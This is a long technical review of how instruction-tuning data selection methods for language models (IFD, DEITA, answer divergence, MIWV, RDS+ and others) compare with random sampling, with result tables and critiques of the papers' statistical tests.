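Diddee and Ippolito compared four selection rules in the same setup: highest ChatGPT grades (as in AlpaGasus), highest IFD scores, DEITA, and longest responses. They trained LLaMA-7B, which the AlpaGasus and IFD experiments had also used. The pools were Dolly, Alpaca, a 196,000-example version of Evol-Instruct, and FLAN, a collection of academic language tasks. Diddee and Ippolito used 88,000 FLAN examples, at most 50 from each of its more than 1,800 tasks.

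With budgets from 1,000 to 10,000, this gave more than 60 configurations, evaluated on four benchmarks. For AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compared the selected-subset model with the three random-subset models on 300 of the 805 prompts. Each response from the selected-subset model was compared with one from a randomly chosen random-subset model, so the result didn't depend on a single random subset. The win rates were length-controlled, a correction the original papers on these methods had not reported.

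Only DEITA beat random sampling in every configuration. The other three methods won on some pools and budgets and lost on others. Even DEITA's lead shrank by nearly 15% when the budget rose from 5,000 to 10,000, and Diddee and Ippolito suggest it might reverse at some larger budget.

In the October 2024 version of their paper, Diddee and Ippolito charted results on Dolly in which IFD was the best of the four methods at a budget of 5,000 examples and the worst at 10,000. A developer who used the smaller budget as a trial run for the larger one would have chosen the worst method. The reversal doesn't show that IFD itself gets worse with scale, because all subsets of Dolly overlap heavily at 10,000 and small chance differences could decide the order.

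Results differed on the verifiable benchmarks. Random sampling scored below all four methods on MMLU but was competitive on the average of seven tasks, especially at larger budgets. Both sets of gaps were small. At a budget of 1,000, for example, the MMLU scores of AlpaGasus, IFD and longest-response selection ranged only from 34.3% to 35.4% across the four pools. A paper that reported only MMLU could therefore show a consistent gain over random sampling that mostly disappears when other tasks are included.

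Random sampling was also competitive on IFEval. The fourth benchmark, LLMBar, tests whether a model can recognize which of two responses follows an instruction. On LLMBar, models trained on the full pool beat those trained on either the selected or the random subsets.

Diddee and Ippolito then repeated the training with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters. The IFEval scores showed no visible correlation with those from training the whole model, and a subset that did well in whole-model training could do poorly with LoRA. Trial runs that save compute by using LoRA are therefore a poor guide to which selection method to use, and some methods cost more to run than training on the whole pool.

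The study has weaknesses, some of which could make selection look worse than it is. Diddee and Ippolito cut each training example off at 512 tokens, which may have removed part of the long responses that the longest-response rule picks. For DEITA, they used a different embedding model and changed the similarity threshold because the default sometimes left too few examples. They also tested only one model, from early 2023, and had no human raters.

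Their check against published results also contains a mistake. They list AlpaGasus's MMLU score as 36.93, but in the original paper that is the score of the model trained on a random subset. The model trained on selected data scored 38.78. Their own version scored 35.2, which is further from the original result than they believed, though some of the gap may be because they used 1,000 examples instead of 9,229.

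These problems make it hard to rank the methods exactly, but they are a weaker explanation for why results changed so much between pools and budgets when everything else stayed the same. A method with a large, general advantage over random sampling should have beaten it in most configurations, and on AlpacaEval only DEITA did.

### New methods that report wins over random sampling

*Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, from April 2026, has the most careful comparison among the newer papers. Its method looks for instructions that the model answers very differently each time. The model generates five answers to each instruction, with settings that encourage variety. The method then turns each answer into an embedding scaled to length 1 and computes two quantities.

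The first is the spread of the answers. If μ is the average of the five embeddings,

D = 1 − ‖μ‖²

Five identical answers give an average of length 1 and a spread of 0. The second quantity, I, is the share of the variation that lies outside its main direction. It is 0 when the answers vary along a single line, and higher when they differ in several unrelated ways. The final score combines the two:

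s = (1 − λ)D + λI

The best results came with λ at 0.4. If three of five answers are identical and the other two are identical to each other but perpendicular to the first three, the spread is 0.48, but all the variation lies along one line, so the score is only 0.29. Five mutually perpendicular answers have a spread of 0.8 and an I of 0.75, for a score of 0.78.

The method groups the pool into 1,000 clusters of similar instructions and takes the highest scorers from each, in proportion to the cluster's size, so that no one kind of instruction fills the subset. The score is based on the assumption that varied answers reveal something the model has yet to learn, but as with IFD, a vague request could also score highly.

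The experiments used Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, with a budget of 10,000 examples from each of three pools: Alpaca-GPT4 (52,000 examples), WizardLM (70,000) and CoT, a collection of worked reasoning (100,000). Each result is the average of five training runs, scored on six benchmarks for reasoning, knowledge and programming, without an LLM judge. The researchers also ran seven older methods, using each method's recommended settings. The table shows how many points several methods gained or lost relative to random sampling. MIG, from 2025, chooses a subset to maximize its total information.

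| Method | Llama, Alpaca-GPT4 | Llama, WizardLM | Llama, CoT | Qwen, Alpaca-GPT4 | Qwen, WizardLM | Qwen, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer divergence | +4.79 | +3.70 | +6.46 | +2.30 | +2.90 | +2.58 |
| Superfiltering | +3.33 | +2.32 | +5.38 | +1.29 | +0.83 | +1.04 |
| IFD | +2.86 | +2.16 | +5.65 | +0.48 | −0.61 | +1.71 |
| MIG | +0.67 | −0.03 | +3.89 | +0.83 | +1.61 | +0.92 |
| ZIP | +0.67 | −2.09 | +4.22 | +1.14 | −0.21 | +0.60 |
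| SelectIT | −0.70 | −2.66 | −1.74 | −1.24 | −1.03 | −0.17 |

Answer divergence beats random sampling in all six settings, by larger margins than most in the AlpaGasus experiments. Superfiltering, which computes IFD with the small GPT-2 model, also beats it in all six. Of the 42 results for the seven older methods, 14 are below random sampling. Nine of those 14 come from WizardLM, and SelectIT is below random sampling in every setting.

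Comparing the selected subset only with the full pool would have exaggerated the benefit of selection for Qwen. On Alpaca-GPT4, the subset chosen by answer divergence beats the full pool by 5.04 points, but a random subset already beats it by 2.74, so more than half of the apparent gain comes from training on fewer examples. For Llama, the random subsets score below the full pool, so the selection rule accounts for the whole improvement.

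Both models' developers had already instruction-tuned them. The main results don't include the models' scores before the extra training, so a higher score could mean that a model learned more from the selected examples or that it lost less of its existing ability. The largest gain, a 6.46-point lead with Llama and CoT, fits the second explanation because about half of it comes from programming, which a collection of worked reasoning wouldn't be expected to teach.

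The five training runs may also have used the same random subset. If so, averaging them would reduce the effect of chance in training but not in the choice of examples. Even so, a single unlucky subset couldn't explain wins on three separate pools.

A more serious concern is how much the method depends on its settings. The researchers varied them one at a time, using Llama and the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset. Random sampling scored 46.06 in this setup.

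| Setting | Average score |
|---|---|
| Default | 50.85 |
| Less varied answers (temperature 1.0 instead of 1.4) | 48.49 |
| More varied answers (temperature 2.0) | 42.92 |
| 200 clusters instead of 1,000 | 45.23 |
| 500 clusters | 46.23 |
| 2,000 clusters | 45.91 |
| Spread only | 43.75 |
| Directions only | 43.88 |

Five of the seven changes to the settings make the method score below random sampling. Doubling the number of clusters from 1,000 to 2,000 lowers the score by 4.94 points, slightly more than the method's advantage over random sampling. These scores come from the same benchmarks as the main results, so using them to choose the defaults could inflate the gain for this model and pool. That is less likely to explain the other five wins. The choice of model for selecting examples mattered much less than the settings. The score fell by 0.66 points when Qwen selected the examples for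 Llama, and by 0.43 when Llama selected them for Qwen. Still, a developer with a different pool couldn't know in advance which number of clusters would work.

*Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning*, from November 2025, uses a model's response to a demonstration. For each pool example, with instruction x and response y, the method finds the most similar other example in the pool and puts it in front of x as a demonstration, C. It then measures how this changes the loss on the response:

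MIWV = L(y|x, C) − L(y|x)

MIWV stands for Model Instruction Weakness Value. A similar solved example should make the response easier to predict. If it makes prediction harder, the researchers take this as a sign that the model is weak at that kind of instruction, and they select the examples with the highest values. An unusual example, whose nearest neighbor is irrelevant, may also get a high value, which they welcome because such examples add variety.

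The MIWV results are averages of three runs, with GPT-4 as the judge. With Llama 2 7B, the top 1% of Alpaca (520 examples) had a winning score of 1.127 against the full pool, and the top 15% reached 1.248. In the paper's tests with LLaMA-7B, random subsets of Alpaca always lost to the full pool, while MIWV subsets won. As with IFD, the judge didn't compare the selected and random subsets directly, so the size of the advantage over random sampling is uncertain.

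The AlpacaEval results are weaker evidence. To save money, the researchers used only 5% of the prompts, about 40. They report win rates of 39.50 for the top 1% and 27.75 for the full pool. The full-pool scores match those published by Li and colleagues to the last digit on every benchmark. If the researchers took them from that earlier paper, the two win rates may come from different numbers of prompts.

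They also tested a version of IFD that uses demonstrations instead of training the model on 1,000 clustered examples. With LLaMA-7B and a 1% budget, this change raised IFD's overall winning score from 0.939 to 1.017, while MIWV scored 1.140. Most of MIWV's advantage over the original IFD therefore came from parts of the method other than demonstrations.

### Where the studies disagree and agree

Newer papers disagree on which older methods work. In the MIWV experiments, IFD lost to the full pool on the WizardLM test prompts at every budget from 1% to 15% and came last among nine methods. It scored 0.853 at 5%, although Li and colleagues had reported a win for the top 5% of Alpaca. In the answer-divergence experiments, however, IFD was one of the strongest older methods.

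In the MIWV paper, SelectIT beat the full pool at three of the four budgets and had the third-highest score at 15%, but it never beat random sampling in the answer-divergence experiments. DEITA was the only consistent winner in Diddee and Ippolito's judged tests, but it came second to last at the 15% budget, with a score of 1.013.

The models, pools and tests differed, so these results could all be right. But in both newer papers, the researchers' own method came first in the main comparison with older methods. Researchers know how to tune their own method and usually run the others with default settings, which may not suit a new pool. In the answer-divergence results, most changes to the defaults were enough to make the method lose to random sampling. Older methods may therefore be better than these comparisons suggest, and the new ones may do worse when someone else uses them.

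Results are more consistent across studies for the lowest-ranked examples, and they show that the scores do help identify poor training data. Llama trained on the 10,000 Alpaca-GPT4 examples with the lowest answer-divergence scores averaged 37.93, about eight points below random sampling, while 10,000 examples from the middle gave 42.69. The lowest-ranked examples also did worst in the IFD and MIWV experiments. The poor results of Diddee and Ippolito's "strict random" subsets fit this pattern.

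Quality grades are less useful when poor examples are only a small part of the training set. Chen and colleagues trained a model on the 39,000 Alpaca examples that ChatGPT graded 4 or higher, leaving out the lowest-graded quarter. This model beat the one trained on the full pool on two of the four judged test sets and showed no advantage on the other two. A random subset contains about the same share of low-graded examples as the full pool, and removing them made little consistent difference in this experiment.

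## Does selection beat random sampling from a million examples?

Selection mostly doesn't beat random sampling, at least on verifiable benchmarks. Xia and colleagues tried six selection methods on two large pools, and none was consistently better than random. Their paper, subtitled *Random Selection is Almost All You Need* (posted October 2024; Findings of EMNLP, November 2025), is the most cited evidence that selection stops working on large pools. But they did only one training run per method in each setting, so they could easily have missed a gain of a point or two.

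### Six methods on two large pools

Xia and colleagues selected data from two pools, OpenHermes 2.5 and the English part of WildChat (about 440,000 conversations). They trained Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B on subsets of 10,000 and 50,000 examples chosen by LESS, IFD, SelectIT, cross-entropy, DiverseEvol or ZIP. They left out methods that rely on ChatGPT, such as AlpaGasus and DEITA, because of the expense.

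The study used only verifiable benchmarks: BBH, GSM8K, HumanEval, MMLU and IFEval. It didn't use an LLM judge, so judge inconsistency or a bias toward long answers can't explain the ties. The study therefore has no evidence on open-ended answers, where earlier papers had reported many of their gains. The average score counts IFEval twice, once with strict marking and once with lenient marking, which gives it a third of the weight.

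Some methods also differed from their original versions. For LESS, Xia and colleagues used 1,000 random examples from the pool as the query set, so it favored examples that resembled the pool as a whole instead of a known task. SelectIT used ratings from one Llama model instead of three. DiverseEvol picked all the examples in each round at once to save memory. These changes may have weakened the methods.

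The table gives average scores at a budget of 10,000 examples. The length method, which Xia and colleagues added later, groups the pool into clusters of similar examples and takes the longest ones from each cluster, taking more from larger clusters in proportion to their size.

| Training data | OpenHermes, Qwen2 | OpenHermes, Llama 3 | WildChat, Qwen2 | WildChat, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 52.90 | 43.24 | 52.90 | 43.24 |
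| Random, lowest of five | 57.04 | 51.64 | 58.52 | 52.79 |
| Random, highest of five | 59.26 | 54.01 | 59.55 | 54.35 |
| LESS | 55.50 | 50.79 | 53.81 | 53.52 |
| IFD | 55.13 | 48.69 | 57.43 | 53.08 |
| SelectIT | 57.99 | 51.79 | 58.72 | 51.15 |
| Cross-entropy | 54.02 | 47.59 | 60.39 | 54.10 |
| DiverseEvol | 59.58 | 53.45 | 59.70 | 52.06 |
| ZIP | 58.76 | 52.89 | 60.50 | 54.59 |
| Length within clusters | 58.20 | 56.23 | 58.58 | 55.51 |
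| Full pool | 59.73 | 57.17 | 61.65 | 54.58 |

On OpenHermes with Qwen2, DiverseEvol scored 0.3 points above the best random draw, while cross-entropy scored three points below the worst. With Llama 3, none of the six original methods beat the best random draw from OpenHermes.

A random 10,000 examples from OpenHermes did not match the full pool either. Llama 3 scored 57.2 overall after training on the full pool and averaged 53.0 with the random subsets. About two-thirds of that gap comes from GSM8K, where the full pool reached 73.2 and the random subsets averaged 57.2. With 50,000 examples, the random average rose to 55.1, still about two points short. Llama 3 evidently kept learning math from examples that a small random subset leaves out. The subtitle's "almost all you need" therefore applies when random sampling is compared with other subsets of the same size, not with the full pool.

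Xia and colleagues also argue that selection works on small pools and loses its advantage as pools grow. Their evidence is a chart of how far each method scored above or below random sampling on BBH with Llama 3, both on the pools from the original papers and on OpenHermes. The chart covers only one benchmark, and OpenHermes is not just larger but also mixes sources, while most of the small pools have a single source. The lost advantage could be due to the mix of sources or the quality of the data as much as to the number of examples.

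### What the significance test can show

For each method, Xia and colleagues ran a one-sided Mann-Whitney test, which ranks two groups of scores together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The 24 p-values ranged from 0.30 to 0.92, all above 0.05, so they concluded that no method scored higher than random sampling. A high p-value doesn't support that conclusion. It means only that the data would not be surprising if the method were no better, and weak data usually give a high p-value even when the method is better.

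The evidence here is weak partly because the test ranks scores from different benchmarks together. Ranking each method's six scores and their average against the 35 corresponding numbers from the five random draws reproduces the published p-values for LESS (0.77), cross-entropy (0.92) and ZIP (0.55) with Llama 3 on OpenHermes. In such a ranking, the large differences between benchmarks hide the smaller differences between methods. Llama 3 scores about 63 on MMLU and 45 on HumanEval, so if a method raised the HumanEval score by ten points, that score would still rank below every MMLU score.

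The test can miss a sizable gain. With Llama 3 on OpenHermes, length selection averaged 3.2 points above the random mean and beat all five random draws, but the same calculation gives it a p-value of 0.13.

Ranking only the averages wouldn't solve the problem. If a method were no different from random sampling, its single run would still have a one-in-six chance of ranking first among the six runs, so the p-value could never fall below 0.17.

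### How far a single run must differ

The five random draws allow a better test, because they show how much scores vary when nobody is selecting anything. On OpenHermes at 10,000 examples, their averages have a standard deviation of 0.80 points for Qwen2 and 0.92 for Llama 3. The test asks whether a sixth random draw could plausibly land as far from the mean of the first five as the selected subset did. If s is the standard deviation of n random draws, the gap needed to stand out at the 5% level is

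gap = t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

The 1/n term accounts for uncertainty in the random mean. With five draws, t is 2.78, so the gap is about 3.04 × s, or 2.4 points for Qwen2 and 2.8 for Llama 3. Both are far more than the one-point lead that Xia and colleagues treat as substantial. The table applies the same calculation to all their settings, including the 50,000-example results in their appendix.

| Setting | Random mean | Standard deviation | Gap needed | Better than random | Worse than random |
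|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, Qwen2, 10,000 | 58.1 | 0.80 | 2.4 | none | LESS, IFD, cross-entropy |
| OpenHermes, Llama 3, 10,000 | 53.0 | 0.92 | 2.8 | length | IFD, cross-entropy |
| WildChat, Qwen2, 10,000 | 59.2 | 0.49 | 1.5 | none | LESS, IFD |
| WildChat, Llama 3, 10,000 | 53.4 | 0.62 | 1.9 | length | SelectIT |
| OpenHermes, Qwen2, 50,000 | 58.2 | 0.74 | 2.2 | DiverseEvol | none |
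| OpenHermes, Llama 3, 50,000 | 55.1 | 0.64 | 2.0 | none | LESS, IFD, SelectIT, ZIP |
| WildChat, Qwen2, 50,000 | 59.6 | 0.49 | 1.5 | ZIP | none |
| WildChat, Llama 3, 50,000 | 53.9 | 0.52 | 1.6 | none | none |

The last row leaves out LESS, IFD and SelectIT. Their scores for that setting in the appendix are identical to their 10,000-example scores on every benchmark, which is probably a copying error.

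That leaves 53 comparisons, of which 12 come out worse than random, 4 better and 37 undecided. Even if no method differed from random sampling, two or three would come out better or worse by chance, and about half of those would be apparent wins. Chance can't plausibly account for all 12 losses. Four wins are also more than expected, but the comparisons within a setting share the same five random draws, so if those draws happened to score low, several methods could appear to win at once.

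Five draws give too imprecise an estimate of the spread to correct for the number of comparisons. If the true spread is the same in all eight settings, pooling them gives a standard deviation of 0.67, and a gap must reach about 2.7 points to be significant after correcting for 53 comparisons. Seven losses and only one win meet that threshold. The win is length selection from OpenHermes with Llama 3 at 10,000.

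The undecided comparisons don't establish that selection and random sampling perform equally well. ZIP led the random mean by 1.2 points on WildChat with Llama 3 at 10,000 examples, but it's unclear from the experiment whether that lead is real. A 90% chance of detecting a true one-point difference on OpenHermes at that budget would require about 14 runs each of the method and of random sampling with Qwen2, and about 18 each with Llama 3.

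### One run can go badly wrong

These calculations treat training noise as fairly regular, but sometimes a single run fails. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the added parameters and the order of the examples. Two runs scored 76.2 and 76.4, and the third scored 68.7. In the third run, 41% of responses lacked the final answer line required by the prompt, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training method measured in the study, including the effect of selecting examples by how well their reasoning was structured. That selection did no better than a random sample of the same size.

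Their models use only part of their parameters for each token and were trained on Greek data, so the size of the swing may not carry over to Qwen2 or Llama 3. But some of the losses in Xia and colleagues' results look similar. Cross-entropy with Qwen2 on OpenHermes scored 55.0 on GSM8K, where the random draws averaged 82.6 and the untuned model scored 72.4. GSM8K accounts for the entire deficit, and cross-entropy was slightly ahead of random on the other five scores. LESS with Llama 3 scored 17.0 on HumanEval at 50,000 examples, where the random draws averaged 45.6.

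A sharp drop in one benchmark score could mean that the subset lacked some kind of example, that the model stopped writing answers in a form the scoring program recognized, or that the run happened to go badly. For cross-entropy, the choice of examples probably mattered, since the GSM8K score returned to 81.1 when Xia and colleagues used the method to select examples within clusters. For LESS on HumanEval, a second run would help distinguish between these explanations.

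IFD's losses are harder to attribute to a bad run because they recur. On OpenHermes, it fell well short of random sampling with both models at 10,000 examples and with Llama 3 at 50,000. Xia and colleagues point to its preference for short examples. The instructions it chose from OpenHermes averaged only 42 tokens.

Results vary between random draws because of chance in both the choice of examples and the training. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) measured the two separately for randomly selected pretraining data, using three seeds for each. Redrawing the data caused less variation than changing the training seed at the smaller of two scales (standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.41 points), but more at the larger scale (0.45 and 0.09). Scoring adds more noise when the test is small and the model's answers vary between attempts. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*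 (2025) found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points when models took math tests repeatedly with different seeds, with the largest on tests of 30 and 40 problems.

### Is length the exception?

Xia and colleagues recommend length selection as a stable way to get good results. Most methods had done better on WildChat than on OpenHermes, although WildChat's conversations are noisier. WildChat's examples are also about three times as long, so the researchers tried selecting for length directly.

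With Llama 3 and 10,000 examples, the method worked on both pools, and its score of 55.5 on WildChat beat the 54.6 from training on the whole pool. With Qwen2 it made no clear difference, scoring 0.1 points above the random mean on OpenHermes and 0.6 below on WildChat. Xia and colleagues suggest that weaker base models gain more from long training texts and that the advantage will shrink as base models improve, but two models are too few to test this.

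The advantage also shrank at the larger budget. On OpenHermes with Llama 3, length selection scored 55.35 at 50,000 examples, against a random mean of 55.11. The extra data raised the random mean by two points and lowered the length selection score by almost one. On WildChat, length selection still led by 1.3 points, less than the 1.6 needed.

Even the clear win at 10,000 examples doesn't show that long examples are better, because they also gave Llama 3 more text to train on. Xia and colleagues didn't compare subsets with equal numbers of tokens. They also ran length selection only once per setting, so we can't tell whether its results are stable.

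### Later tests on pools of similar size

Two later papers include the kinds of methods that Xia and colleagues left out. *MIG* (2025) compares five methods for selecting 50,000 examples from OpenHermes to train Llama 3.1 8B: MIG, DEITA, #InsTag, CaR and QDIT. #InsTag has a language model tag each example by topic, then favors a varied set of examples with many tags. CaR and QDIT both combine quality scores with diversity. On six verifiable benchmarks, the random subset averaged 55.7 and the selected subsets averaged 54.1 to 58.3, with MIG highest.

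MIG's lead of 2.6 points is hard to judge because the paper gives only one score for random sampling, and a method needs a larger lead to stand out from one random draw than from five. If the scores of random draws varied as much as they did for Xia and colleagues' Llama 3 draws of that size from the same pool, the lead needed would be about 2.5 points, and only MIG would exceed it, barely. On the three benchmarks with LLM judges, all five methods beat random sampling by 3.2 to 5.1 points.

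The same paper reports its main results on the Tülu 3 pool of 939,000 examples. *H-MSAE* (Cui, Cui and colleagues, 2026) repeated that experiment with the same pool, base model, budget and benchmarks, using the methods' published code. Both papers report one run per method. The table shows how far each selected subset scored above or below the random subset on the verifiable benchmarks.

| Method | *MIG* | Cui and colleagues |
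|---|---|---|
| MIG | +3.39 | −1.93 |
| DEITA | +1.90 | −0.87 |
| CaR | +1.38 | −0.28 |
| QDIT | +0.96 | −0.82 |
| #InsTag | −0.11 | −0.21 |
| IFD | −2.93 | −1.16 |
| ZIP | −5.06 | −1.58 |

All four methods that beat random sampling in the first experiment lost to it in the second. The random subset's average hardly changed, from 64.25 to 64.56, while MIG's fell from 67.64 to 62.63. Cui and colleagues say differences in hardware and in packing, which joins short examples to fill the model's input, may explain this. MIG's three-point lead in one careful setup disappeared in another that was meant to be nearly the same. Their own method, H-MSAE, selects examples with high DEITA quality scores that cover concepts the subset still lacks, and it controls how many come from each range of lengths. It also lost to random sampling in the second experiment, by 1.5 points.

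Random sampling can also produce an unusually bad run. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a random subset of Tülu 3, the model scored 70.4 on GSM8K and 66.7 on MMLU. The smaller Qwen3-4B, also trained on a random subset, scored higher on both, at 83.5 and 71.7. The 8B model scored at least 80 on GSM8K and 77 on MMLU with each of the eight selected subsets. Seven of those subsets beat random sampling on the verifiable average, by 2.3 to 5.6 points. If the random subset had scored 83 on GSM8K and 78 on MMLU, its average would have ranked in the middle among the selected ones.

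One of their experiments avoids several of these problems. They trained Qwen3-4B on 50,000 examples chosen by H-MSAE and on random subsets with the same mix of lengths, using three seeds for each. On the verifiable benchmarks, H-MSAE averaged 77.6 (standard deviation 0.2) and random sampling averaged 75.1 (standard deviation 1.2). The 2.6-point gap favors selection, and length can't account for much of it. But with only three runs per method and so much spread among the random ones, the gap falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. On the judged benchmarks, the gap was smaller, at 1.9 points, but scores varied by only 0.1 to 0.2 points between seeds, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the gap.

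The judged and verifiable results differed more with Llama 3.1 8B, where the random subset had the highest verifiable average of all nine subsets but scored below six of the eight selected subsets on the judged benchmarks.

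## When does selection beat random sampling?

Selection beats random sampling most clearly when developers have examples of the target task, the pool mixes many kinds of data, and they select only a small share of it. The best evidence comes from targeted methods, which use those examples to choose data. IFD and perplexity, which ignore the task, perform worse than random sampling under the same conditions. Much of the advantage therefore comes from knowing the target task.

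### Seven known tasks and 5.8 million examples

Ivison and colleagues compared nine ways of choosing data for Llama 2 7B: uniform random, balanced random, IFD, two perplexity rules, LESS, RDS+, and two methods that compare texts using a separate embedding model, either GTR or NV-Embed. They built their pool from the source datasets of Tülu 2, a public instruction-tuning collection, without the downsampling its developers used to balance it. About 70% of the examples come from one dataset, Open Orca, and 23% from FLAN. Code Alpaca, a set of programming exercises, supplies only 20,022 examples. A uniform random subset of 10,000 therefore contains about 34 Code Alpaca examples, compared with more than 900 in a balanced subset of the same size.

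Six of the seven tasks are verifiable: MMLU, GSM8K, BBH, HumanEval, SQuAD and TyDiQA, which has questions in nine languages about a given passage. The seventh is AlpacaEval. The query sets range from 8 examples for GSM8K to 500 for SQuAD.

In the first experiment, Ivison and colleagues used the targeted methods to choose a separate 10,000 examples for each task, and tested each resulting model only on the task its data was chosen for. They did this with the full pool and with a random 200,000 examples from it. They then used each method to choose a single set of 326,000 examples, the same size as Tülu 2, for all seven tasks. The table gives average scores over the seven tasks.

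| Method | One task at a time, pool of 200,000 | One task at a time, pool of 5.8 million | All tasks at once, pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run | not run |
| GTR embeddings | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| NV-Embed embeddings | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| Balanced random | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Uniform random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
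| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |

RDS+ came first in all three settings. It beat balanced random sampling by 4.2 points on the small pool and 9.4 on the large one. GTR also improved with the larger pool, but IFD, NV-Embed and both perplexity rules got worse. A larger pool contains more examples that suit the task, but also more of the kind that a poor rule selects.

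IFD's average makes it look worse than it was on most tasks. When it chose data for all tasks at once, it trailed balanced random sampling by 11.8 points on average, and about 10 of those points came from SQuAD, where it scored 17.0 against 87.9. SQuAD compares the words of the model's answer with a short reference answer, so a correct answer scores badly if it is part of a long sentence. IFD favored ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, which may have taught the model to give long answers. Still, IFD also trailed on MMLU, BBH, TyDiQA and HumanEval.

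Ivison and colleagues repeated the all-tasks experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a 4.8-million-example pool built from the sources of Tülu 3, the successor to Tülu 2. With 939,000 examples, RDS+ averaged 76.1 and balanced random sampling 74.7.

### Where the lead comes from

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table shows how many points RDS+ gained or lost relative to balanced random sampling on each verifiable task. The second row gives the budget as a share of the pool.

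| | One task, small pool | One task, large pool | All tasks, Tülu 2 pool | All tasks, Tülu 3 pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pool | 5% | 0.2% | 5.6% | 20% |
| MMLU | +1.6 | +2.2 | −1.3 | +0.4 |
| GSM8K | +4.3 | +17.4 | +13.4 | +1.6 |
| BBH | +2.0 | +2.7 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| TyDiQA | +1.6 | +4.0 | +5.6 | +3.3 |
| HumanEval | +3.9 | +4.2 | +2.9 | −3.4 |
| SQuAD | +7.6 | +10.5 | +1.1 | +2.8 |
| Average of the six | +3.5 | +6.8 | +3.6 | +0.5 |

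With Llama 2 and the large pool, GSM8K accounts for much of selection's advantage. The model scored 16.5 on GSM8K after training on a balanced random subset and 33.9 after training on the examples RDS+ chose for that test. Those examples included an unusually large share of worked reasoning, which helps with GSM8K's multi-step arithmetic. Scores on MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, changed little.

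With Llama 3.1 and the Tülu 3 pool, RDS+ beat random sampling on four verifiable tasks and lost on two, leading by an average of only half a point across the six. About three-quarters of its 1.4-point lead over all seven tasks comes from AlpacaEval, the only task scored by an LLM judge.

That lead could also be due to chance. The random scores are averages of three runs, but RDS+ had only one. If scores varied as much between runs as they did among Xia and colleagues' random draws, RDS+ would need a lead of about 1.6 points to be distinguishable from chance. Its leads with Llama 2 are well above that.

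Balancing the sources achieves part of the gain without any scoring. In the all-tasks experiment on the Tülu 2 pool, compared with uniform random sampling, RDS+ scored 6.4 points higher and balanced random sampling scored 3.0 points higher. On the Tülu 3 pool, balancing barely changed the average, but HumanEval rose from 76.4 to 87.2 and GSM8K fell from 81.2 to 76.0. This is probably because more than half of that pool comes from a single collection of math problems, which balancing cuts back.

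The rule for combining the tasks mattered as much as the similarity measure. When Ivison and colleagues ranked examples by their average similarity to all seven tasks, instead of picking examples for each task in turn, the RDS+ score fell from 50.9 to 47.9, barely above balanced random sampling. The GTR score fell from 48.0 to 44.9, below balanced random sampling.

They also chose the details of RDS+ by testing variants on the same seven tasks, which could inflate the final version's scores. This can't explain the whole lead on the small pool, because every variant they report scored between 43.2 and 45.8, above balanced random sampling at 42.2.

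### How much the queries give away

The targeted methods used information that random sampling lacked. Their queries came from the same distribution as the test questions, and for GSM8K, BBH and TyDiQA they were the same examples that demonstrate the task in the test prompt. This isn't cheating, because the methods didn't use the test questions themselves. But the queries show the format of a good answer as well as the subject, and a method can gain by matching either.

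Ivison and colleagues tested RDS+ without such queries by giving it prompts from Arena-Hard, which come from real users' requests. On the Tülu 2 pool, the average score was 50.4, almost as high as with the original queries, and they concluded that a high-quality query set generalizes to unseen tasks. The individual scores support a narrower conclusion, since the only large gains were on GSM8K and on AlpacaEval, which resembles Arena-Hard. On four of the other five tasks, the model did worse than with balanced random data.

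On the Tülu 3 pool, the same substitution lowered the average to 67.3, more than seven points below random sampling. Scores on SQuAD and TyDiQA, which require short answers taken from a passage, each fell about 20 points below the balanced random subset. Queries from WildChat, another source of real conversations, gave 47.8 on the Tülu 2 pool, about the same as balanced random sampling. A developer who guesses the task wrongly can therefore end up with a worse model than one who samples at random.

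### Smaller budgets and repeated runs

Nayak and colleagues tested targeted selection by training Llama 2 7B on 500 to 10,000 examples from Ivison and colleagues' 200,000-example pool, with three training runs for each method. They evaluated the models on BBH, GSM8K, HumanEval, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They dropped AlpacaEval because judging so many comparisons would have cost too much, and they dropped MMLU and SQuAD because scores on both had largely leveled off.

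Earlier papers had changed both the data representation and the rule for picking examples, so it was unclear which change produced a gain. Nayak and colleagues varied the two separately. They compared LESS gradients, the hidden states that RDS+ uses, and GTR embeddings as representations.

Their first experiment tested whether closeness to the queries predicts usefulness. They sorted the pool into ten groups, from nearest to farthest, and trained a model on 500 examples from each. With LESS gradients, the loss on the queries rose steadily with distance. With the other two representations, the loss followed no consistent pattern, and sometimes the farthest group gave the lowest loss.

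LESS has a built-in advantage on this measure because it selects for lower loss on those same queries. Test accuracy is more informative. When the data was sorted by LESS, accuracy fell with distance from the queries on most tasks. But the group nearest by GTR gave better accuracy than the group nearest by LESS on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher loss, so the representation that best predicts loss doesn't necessarily select the best training data.

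Nayak and colleagues also divided the nearest tenth of the pool into ten smaller groups. LESS still ranked these groups correctly by loss, but models trained on them hardly differed in test accuracy. Once examples are roughly relevant to the task, many subsets seem to work about equally well.

They next compared the three representations across budgets, always picking examples by the round-robin rule. LESS did best on BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, while RDS+ did best on GSM8K. Random sampling usually trailed the targeted methods at the smallest budgets and became more competitive as the budget grew. On HumanEval it roughly matched RDS+ at the larger budgets, and on TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro it matched or beat some of the targeted methods.

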